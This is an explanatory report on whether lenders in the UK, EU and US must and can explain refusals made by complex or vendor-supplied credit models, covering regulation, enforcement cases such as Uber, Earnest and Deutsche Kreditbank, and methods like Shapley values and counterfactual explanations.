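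The 2020 guidance still appears to apply, though with less authority than before. It was never a statutory code, it predates the new articles, and the ICO placed it under review after the 2025 Act passed. The March 2026 draft updates separate guidance on automated decisions, so it does not replace the advice on black boxes. A lender can still use the 2020 conditions as good practice, but meeting them does not prove compliance with Article 22C.

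### What the Consumer Duty means for a refused applicant

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They should also communicate so that customers can make effective, timely and properly informed decisions.

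The Duty does not entitle Ruiz to a loan, and it contains no equivalent of the US rule that a lender must state its principal reasons. She would have to argue indirectly, from the harm an unexplained refusal could cause. If the letter says only that she "did not meet our criteria", she has no reason to check her credit file. She might apply elsewhere, be refused again because of the same error, and end up with a more expensive loan. A lender could foresee that harm and easily prevent it by naming the missed payments.

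The argument is reasonable, but a lender could reply that it had sent a clear letter, told her which credit bureau it used and offered a helpline. The FCA judges firms by what is reasonable in the circumstances, so it might accept this reply. Ruiz could not sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but she could complain to the lender and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between customers and financial firms.

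The older Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives her a more definite right. Under section 157, a lender that turns down an application because of information from a credit reference agency must say so and identify the agency. The lender does not have to say what the information was, but she can ask the agency for her file and have mistakes corrected.

### The PRA and explainability

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A specialist car lender outside that group would not have to follow it.

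Under the statement, explainability is one factor in how risky a model is. Banks should sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and examine the higher tiers more rigorously. When they assess the complexity of a model that uses newer techniques, they may also consider how interpretable, explainable and transparent it is, and whether its design or data could introduce bias. An opaque model could therefore need stricter validation, tighter limits on its use or closer monitoring. The PRA does not set a minimum level of explainability.

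It is firmer than US supervisors about vendors. A bank's board stays responsible for model risk when the bank buys a model. The bank should make sure the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standards, and should also validate its own use of the model and monitor the results. This would be difficult if the vendor refused to disclose anything. These checks protect the bank's finances, but they don't include reviewing Ruiz's letter.

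The PRA, the Bank of England and the FCA considered more specific rules for AI in Discussion Paper 5/22, published in October 2022. They asked whether existing rules were adequate for AI, including for models that are hard to explain. Most respondents thought existing governance rules were adequate, and many wanted guidance on applying them. The paper did not lead to a separate AI rulebook.

### The MPs' criticism and the Mills Review

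In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It listed opaque credit and insurance decisions among the dangers. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they oversee.

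That same month the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance under Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) noted that the review followed the MPs' criticism. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, was mostly about the future. It found the regulatory framework sound and reported that firms wanted clarity about existing rules, not different ones. In Mills's view, the Consumer Duty works well when AI supports human decisions but comes under strain when systems act continuously with little human involvement, because firms find it harder to show that customers understand what is happening.

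Mills organises the subject by the AI's autonomy, on a scale from a person using AI as a tool to a person only watching it act. He points out that adding AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic barely changes its position on this scale, since no human was deciding before. But the scale therefore barely reflects what changed for Ruiz. If the lender replaced an automatic scorecard with a black-box model, the employees' role would stay the same, but the reasons for each refusal would become much harder to find.

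Mills does warn elsewhere in the review that AI systems can be difficult to interpret, which can hide bias and weaken oversight. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally answerable for their part of a firm, and he sees a possible gap in it if nobody can trace who was responsible for an AI system's decision. But none of his seven main recommendations concerns reasons for refusing credit.

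The recommendations do not bind the FCA. Its chair, Ashley Alder, defended the regulator's reliance on principles and outcomes, according to the FCA. The FCA also promised that later in 2026 it would publish examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. These could help lenders if they showed what an adequate refusal letter looked like, but they would not create a new duty to send one.

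### When the vendor will not reveal its workings

In a 2024 survey of nearly 120 financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34 per cent said they understood them completely. Models from outside suppliers accounted for about a third of all uses. Of the firms using AI, 81 per cent said they used some method to explain it. These answers were self-assessments, and the survey did not test whether firms could explain a particular decision.

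Suppose Ruiz's lender buys only the figure of 9 per cent from a vendor that holds data about her, and the vendor will not say how it calculated it. The legal regime determines who owes her an explanation.

| | Who owes Ruiz an explanation | Effect of the vendor's secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 22C of the UK GDPR** | The lender, without being asked | The article has no exception for trade secrets |
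| **Right of access to data** | The lender, on request. The vendor must also give her the data it holds, and perhaps explain the score | The vendor may try to protect its method, but not simply withhold her data |
| **Consumer Duty** | The lender must communicate clearly, but has no express duty to give reasons | The lender stays responsible for the outcome |
| **Consumer Credit Act** | The lender must name the vendor if it is a credit reference agency | None, since the lender need not explain the score |
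| **SS1/23** | Nobody. A bank within its scope answers to the PRA | The bank may need to limit or stop its use of the score |

The vendor's position under the right of access is the least certain. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* describes how the EU's *SCHUFA* ruling extended Article 22 to firms that supply scores. If a UK court took the same view, the vendor would owe Ruiz its own explanation; otherwise, she would have to rely on the lender for one. The new Article 22C covers decisions taken "by or on behalf of" a firm, so the lender could not avoid its duty by outsourcing the calculation.

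The lender could not meet that duty by telling Ruiz that her score was too high, because the ICO, in its draft, expects it to identify the factors behind the decision. It would also be unwise to rely only on a vendor's contractual promise that everything is lawful. The ICO says in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that organisations need to understand the systems they "build, buy or use", and need evidence from suppliers as well as contractual assurances. Although that report is about online advertising, the ICO presents it as an application of existing law.

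The lender has three lawful options. It can persuade the vendor to supply the main factors with each score, give a trained employee real power over every decision, or find another vendor. The second option is weaker than it looks, because an employee who sees only the figure of 9 per cent has little to review. The lender also needs the vendor's cooperation to rerun the model with altered data, which it could do itself if it had bought the software rather than the score. UK law has no equivalent of Article 13 of the EU's AI Act to compel that cooperation, so lenders have to negotiate for explanations before they sign the contract.

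## Have firms been penalised for failing to explain decisions?

Authorities have penalised a few firms for failing to explain automated decisions, mostly in Europe. Most of these firms had either given people no real reasons or refused to give reasons, citing trade secrecy. None is known to have argued that its model was too complex to explain, so the rule that complexity is no excuse remains largely untested.

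In the last five cases in this table, the main complaint was about something other than a missing or false explanation.

| Case | Main fault alleged or found | The firm's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest, a US student lender (Massachusetts attorney general, 2025) | Discrimination and inaccurate refusal letters | Denied the allegations | $2.5 million settlement |
| Unnamed US car lenders (CFPB examiners, 2025) | No check that their stated reasons were accurate | Changed their procedures | Instructions to test their methods, no published penalty |
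| Deutsche Kreditbank (Berlin, 2023) | No comprehensible reasons for refusing a credit card | Paid the fine | €300,000 |
| Unnamed finance company (Hamburg, 2025) | Inadequate answers to refused applicants | Accepted the fine | €492,000 |
| Uber and Ola, ride-hailing companies (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023) | Withholding information about automated decisions | Pleaded trade secrecy | Order to disclose, then €584,000 against Uber for not complying |
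| SCHUFA, the credit agency (Germany's top civil court, 2026) | Withholding how it weighs data in its scores | Pleaded trade secrecy | Four cases sent back for rehearing |
| Uber (Dutch data protection authority, 2026) | Deactivating drivers without human involvement | Disputes the decision and plans to appeal | €824,990,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card (New York, 2021) | Alleged discrimination against women | Explained the disputed decisions to the regulator | No violation found |
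| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (FTC, 2023) | False shoplifting alerts from facial recognition | Disputed the allegations | Five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance |
| TransUnion, a credit bureau (FTC and CFPB, 2023) | Inaccurate reports on prospective tenants | Settled | $15 million |
| Poste Italiane, Italy's postal company (Italian authority, 2026) | Deficient privacy notice for loans | Cited "privacy fatigue" among customers | €48,000 |

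### Missing and generic reasons

The Berlin case began when a customer applied online for a bank's credit card. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank. The bank's algorithm combined his answers about his income and occupation with data from other sources, then rejected him without giving a specific reason. He doubted the result because he had a good credit score and a high regular income. When the bank would not give him a clear explanation, he complained to Berlin's data protection authority.

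The algorithm applied criteria and rules that the bank had set in advance, according to *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), so the bank could have looked up which rules the applicant had failed. The Berlin authority considered the bank's high turnover and its deliberate design of the application process when setting the fine. The bank has since paid, according to the news agency dpa's *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024).

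The Hamburg case was similar but involved several customers. They had good credit, but the company automatically refused their credit card applications. When they asked for reasons, the company's answers fell short of what the GDPR requires, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an announcement by the city's data protection authority. The company then worked hard to improve how it answers such requests, so the authority reduced the fine considerably. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly. He did not describe the company's model, so its opacity may have been part of the problem.

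These fines are small for a bank but large by the standards of the authorities that imposed them. The Berlin fine was more than half of the total its authority imposed in 2023. The Hamburg fine was almost two-thirds of the total its authority had imposed in 2025 by the end of September.

### Pleas of trade secrecy

A group of London drivers, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), took Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, they wanted to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. When those drivers asked for more information, Uber sent only a general description of the personal data involved, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April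 2023*.

Uber argued that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets and that, if it revealed them, drivers could get around the checks and competitors could take advantage, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal mostly sided with the drivers in three rulings on 4 April 2023. It required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Secrecy might justify withholding some details, but Metikoš notes that the court considered it neither necessary nor proportionate to withhold everything.

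A company with an opaque model could find it hard to state those weights. If Uber or Ola had been unable to do so, they would have had good reason to tell the court at this point, but Metikoš describes only their argument about trade secrets.

The court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, so one driver lost. According to BDK Advokati, Uber had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation, which made it plausible that a human had really been involved. Metikoš criticised this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He preferred the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 had ordered a firm to explain a decision that was not fully automated.

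Uber won in part when the drivers returned to court, but on 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that it had still not properly explained why it dismissed two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), by the EU agency Eurofound. The judge also questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the union supporting the drivers.

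This is the most direct example of a penalty for failing to explain, because the sum grew each day the drivers went without an adequate answer. Uber owed the money to the drivers themselves. But Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reported that the court accepted Uber's explanation for dismissing a third driver. Uber could evidently explain at least some of these decisions, so its failure in the other two cases probably had little to do with complexity.

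SCHUFA claimed trade secrecy in Germany, as Dun & Bradstreet had in Austria. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim and held that the agency must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They sent four cases back to a court in Dresden, which must decide how much SCHUFA has to reveal. The campaign group noyb has accused another credit bureau, CRIF, of giving cursory or inadequate explanations of its scores, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

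The firms in these cases did not argue that their models were too complex to explain. The main reason may be that this would mean admitting they could not comply with the law, which few lawyers would advise. A firm that claims trade secrecy implies only that it has an explanation it would rather not share.

### The two closest cases

No published case truly tests the rule, which would require an authority to penalise a firm that could not identify its reasons because its model was too complex. Two US cases come close.

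The first case concerns Earnest, which refinances and issues student loans. The Massachusetts attorney general made the following allegations in a settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. When employees rejected an applicant, they had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models gave weight to details of an applicant's education, such as degree type and school rank, but versions of the menu left some of these out. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

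That was a software and record-keeping problem that could have happened with the simplest scorecard. Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with variables and weights chosen by people. The company could have fixed the letters by adding items to the menu.

Earnest later used a separate model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes that model produced no specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant "without insight as to why the model declined the application". The applicant had no way of knowing that the reason given was a guess. This is the closest the published record comes to a black-box refusal.

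The attorney general's office alleged that the letters broke federal credit law and therefore the state's consumer protection law. The office also alleged that Earnest's models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. Earnest denied all the allegations. The $2.5 million settlement covers all these claims and does not specify an amount for the letters.

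The settlement's other terms matter more for the rule. Earnest agreed to adopt methods to ensure that its lending models are interpretable, and to make it possible to check the accuracy of each reason in every letter. Regulation B does not explicitly require either. Under this agreement, Ruiz's lender would have needed a way to verify both that its method usually picked the right factors and that the missed payments counted against her in particular.

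These terms bind only Earnest and its successors. The document does not define "interpretable", so the company might argue that a complex model with a good explanation tool qualifies. Because Earnest settled without admitting anything, no court has ruled on whether its letters were unlawful or whether the law requires interpretable models.

The second case comes from the CFPB's examinations of car lenders, some of which used models with more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before including them, and they kept any that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring how much each contributed. Examiners therefore had good reason to doubt that the lenders could identify which inputs had led to a refusal.

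The CFPB reported in January 2025 that examiners had told the lenders to test and validate the methods they used to choose reasons. The lenders revised their procedures and submitted reports on their efforts, which the examiners were still reviewing. The CFPB announced no fines, and no compensation for people who might have received the wrong reasons.

The examiners criticised how the lenders checked their reasons, but did not report that any particular letter was false. The lenders may have been sending accurate reasons without evidence that they were accurate. Industry lawyers thought the Bureau had given its clearest directives yet on how lenders derive reasons from machine-learning models, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025). But the Bureau again did not say what a lender's method would have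 to achieve to pass.

### Cases about other harms

Uber's 2026 fine is by far the largest in the table and could easily be mistaken for a penalty for opacity. The case began with a collective complaint that a French human rights association filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

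The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and sometimes permanently removed those with low ratings, without human involvement. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about profiling. It based these findings on Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's main offence was therefore letting software make the decisions, and even a clear explanation would not have made them lawful.

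Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority had set the fine at a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Courts often reduce or overturn such fines on appeal, so the final sum may be much lower.

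The Apple Card became a well-known example of a "black box", although Goldman Sachs, the bank behind it, could explain its decisions. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

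The bank could name the factors behind its decision about every person who had complained to the regulator. These included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. However, the bank had not given its staff a way to pass the explanations on to customers. The regulator criticised the bank for leaving customers confused, but noted that lenders had to explain only refusals, and many of the complaints were about credit limits.

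This is limited evidence about the model. The regulator found that the decisions looked consistent with the bank's lending policy, but it did not report testing whether the factors the bank named were the ones that had most affected the model's output. The CFPB later penalised Apple and Goldman Sachs over the same card, but for wrongful charges and mishandled disputes, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*.

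Two FTC cases from 2023 involved people harmed by errors they could not see. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that staff had followed or searched some of them. The company had not told shoppers it used the technology. In the other case, the FTC and the CFPB accused TransUnion's tenant-screening business of reporting inaccurate eviction records and failing to tell renters which companies had supplied the records. Better explanations would have helped people challenge the mistakes, but the agencies acted mainly because the firms had failed to prevent them.

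In the Italian case, an employee of Poste Italiane applied through the company for a loan from Deutsche Bank and was refused. She complained that the bank had entered her existing debts and net income on a platform it shared with Poste, according to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*. Her problem was that too many people could see why the bank had refused her. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Italy's authority fined Poste over a short privacy notice that never named Deutsche Bank.

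### Why there are so few cases

Some cases are confidential. The CFPB does not name the lenders it examines, and it generally writes about "institutions" even when a finding concerns only one. Its car lenders could therefore be a single company or a large part of the market. The Hamburg authority did not name the company it fined. According to the law firm CMS, the Dutch authority decides for itself which fines to publish. There must be other such cases, but nobody outside the authorities can say how many.

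When a case is settled, the public learns that it existed but not what the firm argued. Earnest or the company in Hamburg might have told investigators that its model was too complicated to explain, but no judgment would record it. Lawyers at Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody in the industry had suggested that advanced technology was exempt from consumer protection law. They advise lenders, so they are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in presenting the industry as law-abiding.

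The most convincing explanation is that applicants rarely know when a reason is false. The customers in Berlin and Hamburg complained because they had good credit and had received no proper answer. In the other cases, the explanations looked adequate, and it took officials with access to the firms' records to question them. Investigators identified the inaccurate reasons at Earnest using the company's policies and internal messages, and examiners found that the car lenders had failed to check the reasons they gave.

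Even applicants who suspect something is wrong have little to gain by suing, and a person refused a credit card usually just applies for another. CMS notes that damages in Dutch data protection cases have so far mattered less than fines, possibly because courts award small amounts. The drivers who sued Uber had support from a union or campaign groups.

It is also possible that most firms comply. The Apple Card investigation offers some support for this, as does the requirement that US lenders give reasons, or offer them, with every refusal. That requirement may be why the US cases concern inaccurate or unchecked reasons, while the German fines concern reasons that the firms never properly gave. But the car lenders had not tested their own letters, so they could not have known whether they were complying, and a lack of penalties is poor evidence that the reasons in such letters are true.

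Changed enforcement priorities matter mainly in the United States. The CFPB published its findings on car lenders in January 2025 and withdrew its circulars on black-box models four months later. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as the latest example of states acting after federal agencies had scaled back enforcement. But the CFPB's change of leadership cannot explain the earlier lack of penalties. The Bureau had already had more than two and a half years under its 2022 circular, and it does not appear to have publicly penalised any lender for using a model the lender could not explain.

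No comparable fine appears to be public in the UK, where the new duty to give information about automated decisions is less than a year old. The London drivers obtained their explanations through Dutch courts, which also imposed the penalties.

Enforcement is also slow. Uber was fined six years after the French drivers complained. Earnest stopped using one of the disputed variables in its refinancing model in 2017, almost eight years before it settled. If other cases take as long, penalties for the opaque models that lenders adopted in the mid-2020s may not come until the early 2030s.

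## Can the reasons of a complex model be stated accurately?

A lender can usually state a complex model's reasons accurately if it can rerun the model and has decided what it means by a reason. A computer can work out how the score would change if some of the applicant's data were different, however many inputs the model has. It is harder to decide which of several true statements is the principal reason, but this difficulty exists even with a simple scorecard. The least reliable explanations come from tools that nobody has tested on the model and from language models that describe their own decisions.

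### Two correct answers from one scorecard

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and approves anyone who reaches 150 points. One applicant scores 115 and is denied. The commentary to Regulation B suggests two ways to choose the reasons for her denial. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average.

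| | Card utilisation | Credit history | Recent enquiries | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The applicant** | 20 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 115 |
| **Average near the pass mark** | 35 | 50 | 30 | 38 | 153 |
| Her shortfall | 15 | 20 | 5 | none | |
| **Average of all applicants** | 50 | 45 | 42 | 43 | 180 |
| Her shortfall | 30 | 15 | 17 | 3 | |

When the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, her worst factor is credit history, followed by utilisation (the share of her available credit she is using). When she is compared with everyone, her worst factor is utilisation, followed by enquiries. A letter giving two reasons would therefore include credit history under the first method but not the second.

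Both letters would be accurate, because they make different comparisons. The first comparison better explains the refusal, since she needed to reach the pass mark, not the average, but the commentary accepts both. Listing four reasons would hide most of the disagreement between the two comparisons here, but not in a model with dozens of factors.

In a model that adds up points for each input, the lender knows that an applicant's utilisation earned 20 points, whatever else was in her file. If the inputs interact, the effect of her utilisation depends on the rest of her file, so the lender has to construct a figure for it.

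### Shapley values

The most common way to construct it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. To apply the rule to Ruiz, the lender picks a reference applicant, such as someone who was only just approved. It starts with that person's data, replaces one fact at a time with Ruiz's, and records how much each replacement raises the estimated risk. The order matters if the facts interact, so the lender averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

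φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the factors in *S* have Ruiz's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The second is the effect of switching *i* to Ruiz's value.

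Shapley values always add up to the gap between the two applicants. If the reference applicant's estimated risk was 6.9 per cent, the values would divide up the 2.1 percentage points that separate her from Ruiz. On a scorecard, where factors don't interact, each value is the applicant's shortfall on that factor. The two methods in the commentary are therefore Shapley calculations with different reference groups, so Shapley values are a natural way to extend the official examples to complex models.

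Mathematicians have proved that no other way of dividing the output has a certain set of desirable properties, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen the reference and the function *v*, and it does not determine which reference to choose.

The calculation can also be enormous. With 600 inputs there are 2⁶⁰⁰ sets to consider, a number with 181 digits. Fast exact methods exist for some kinds of model, but the popular software package SHAP often estimates the values from a sample of sets. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), one decision can receive several explanations, depending on which sets the software samples, which comparison group's data it uses to replace missing inputs, and random variation in the model's training. The lender can reduce the first two sources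 of variation by sampling more sets and keeping the comparison group the same. A retrained model is a different model and may have different reasons, so the third source is not an error in the explanation.

If the lender sorts its 600 inputs into 12 categories that could appear in a letter, there are only 4,096 sets of categories, and a computer can try all of them. However, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that a group's value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model refuses only people who have a payment 30 days late, another 60 days late and a recent move. If the three inputs are treated separately, each is assigned a third of the refusal, so late payments account for two-thirds in total. If the lender groups the late payments first, they account for half and the move for the other half. The lender has to choose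 the groups before it calculates, and they should match the reasons it will print.

### The same values for opposite models

Even exact Shapley values leave out something Ruiz would want to know. Two simple models could look only at missed payments and recent moves, with one refusing people who have both and the other refusing people who have either.

| Applicant's record | Model that refuses if both are bad | Model that refuses if either is bad |
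|---|---|---|
| Both good | Approved | Approved |
| Only the payments bad | Approved | Refused |
| Only the move bad | Approved | Refused |
| Both bad, like Ruiz | Refused | Refused |
| **Shapley values for Ruiz** | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| **After she corrects the payments** | Approved | Still refused |

A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the reference is an applicant with a good record. In the first model, switching one fact to Ruiz's value changes nothing, and then switching the other causes the refusal. Each fact is switched last in half the possible orders, so each scores 0.5. In the second model, the fact switched first causes the refusal and the other adds nothing, so each again scores 0.5. The explanations are identical, but if the other woman's missed payments were removed, the first model would approve Ruiz's loan and the second would refuse it again.

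A letter that named both factors would be accurate for both models and would probably satisfy Regulation B, because the lender does not have to say how a factor counted. It would be a weaker answer in the EU, where the lender has to explain the procedure it actually applied.

Interactions between inputs can also keep the most useful reason out of the letter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure for choosing reasons that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related inputs, calculates each group's Shapley value against an approved reference profile, and reports the largest. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late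 payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

The procedure splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter that gives two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If that figure were wrong, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

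Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve the problem in this example but fail in others. In the model that refuses people for either problem, an applicant with both would still be refused if only one were fixed, so both factors would score zero and the lender would have no reasons to give. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that Regulation B does not settle how a lender should treat such joint effects. They find more support in the rules for using an applicant close to the pass mark as the reference. The Wells Fargo procedure allows that choice, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every input.

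Standard tests of accuracy can also contradict each other. One test removes the factors that the explanation names and checks whether the score improves. Another keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays bad. Suppose Ruiz's letter blamed only the missed payments. The letter passes the first test and fails the second for the model that refuses only when both problems are present, and the results are reversed for the model that refuses when either is present. Asking whether a letter is "faithful" therefore doesn't specify what an examiner should check. Once the lender says whether it means "this was enough to refuse you" or "you would have been approved without this", anyone with the model can check the claim.

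### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual makes the second kind of claim explicitly. When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2017, they framed it as a search for altered data *x′* that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises the gap between the model's output *f*(*x′*) and the output the applicant wants, *y′*, and the second penalises distance from her real data *x*. The search increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target, so the result is roughly the smallest change that would have altered the decision. They suggested measuring distance relative to how much each input usually varies between people, so that an extra year at an address and an extra euro of income do not count equally.

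The lender can check the answer exactly by rerunning the model, but there is usually more than one answer. Ruiz's estimate might fall to 6 per cent without the missed payments, to 6.5 per cent if she had moved three years earlier, and to 6.9 per cent if she earned a quarter more. All three statements would be true. Which change is the "smallest" depends on how the lender weighs a missed payment against a year at one address, and a lender that preferred not to discuss its payment data could choose a scale that made the income change the smallest. In the US, giving only one counterfactual could also omit a principal reason, which Regulation B does not allow. The obvious remedy is to report several counterfactuals.

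Counterfactuals do distinguish the two simple models. If the model decides against Ruiz only when both problems are present, fixing either one is enough to change the decision. If either problem alone is sufficient, Ruiz must fix both, and a correct counterfactual includes both changes.

Real rules often work like the second model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) converted seven sets of rules into programs, covering software access and US benefits such as food assistance, and calculated the reasons for every possible denial. In six of the seven, when several reasons applied, fixing only one would almost never have reversed the denial. For example, a family might apply for public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which bars admission. A letter that mentions only the assets is correct, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it will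 be turned down again because of the house.

### How well the commercial tools work

The most thorough public test on lending data is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford. They trained several models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression with 44 inputs, which works much like a scorecard. The complex ones were a neural network and XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, and both could use more than 600 inputs. The researchers then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom the XGBoost model would have refused, and used tools from five companies and four open-source tools to identify the four inputs that drove each refusal.

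Most of the tools used SHAP. The others used LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, scores them with the model, and fits a simple formula to the results.

Nobody knew the model's true reasons, so the researchers checked the tools' answers indirectly. They looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four inputs a tool had named. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should have refused these applicants too. They also improved the four inputs and counted how many applicants the model would then approve. In both tests, they compared the inputs the tools named with four picked at random.

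| | SHAP, largest harmful effects | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes approved, complex models (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Look-alikes approved, logistic regression (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Applicants approved after improvements, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Applicants approved after improvements, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Inputs that two such tools both named, complex models | 1.8 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 | |
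| Inputs that two such tools both named, logistic regression | 2.4 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 | |

The best tools performed about as well on complex models as on the simple one. This is strong evidence that complexity alone does not make accurate reasons impossible. LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, so a lender using it could have sent thousands of letters with reasons barely more informative than random ones, and no one could have told this from the letters.

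Small choices also mattered, and SHAP tools that ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction did worse than those that considered only harmful effects. An input with a large effect may have helped the applicant, so under the first method Ruiz's letter might have listed her steady income as a reason for refusing her.

However, two good tools still identified different inputs more often than not. Blattner and colleagues argue that grouping related inputs, such as payments 30 and 60 days late, removes most of this disagreement, but their figures only partly support this. When they sorted inputs into 14 categories, agreement between the better SHAP tools on complex models rose from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 only with four very broad categories based on the type of loan, where tools would often agree by chance.

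The study is also a limited guide to real letters. The credit bureau concealed the names of some inputs, so nobody could test the last step, in which a lender translates inputs into reasons a customer can understand. The tests ranked the tools against each other and against chance, but could not show that the best tool had found the most important inputs.

In a second task, companies had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. On average, their suggestions worked for 80 per cent of applicants under the logistic regression but only 36 per cent under XGBoost. Two companies' suggestions for the same XGBoost refusal usually had no input in common, partly because there are many routes to approval. Many applicants were also so far from the threshold that no small, realistic change would have helped, and an honest letter would have to include that fact.

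### Manipulated explanations and hidden causes

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that data scientists often got conflicting explanations from different tools and had no principled way to choose between them. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues pointed out the same year that a firm with something to hide can exploit this by picking the explanation that is hardest to contest.

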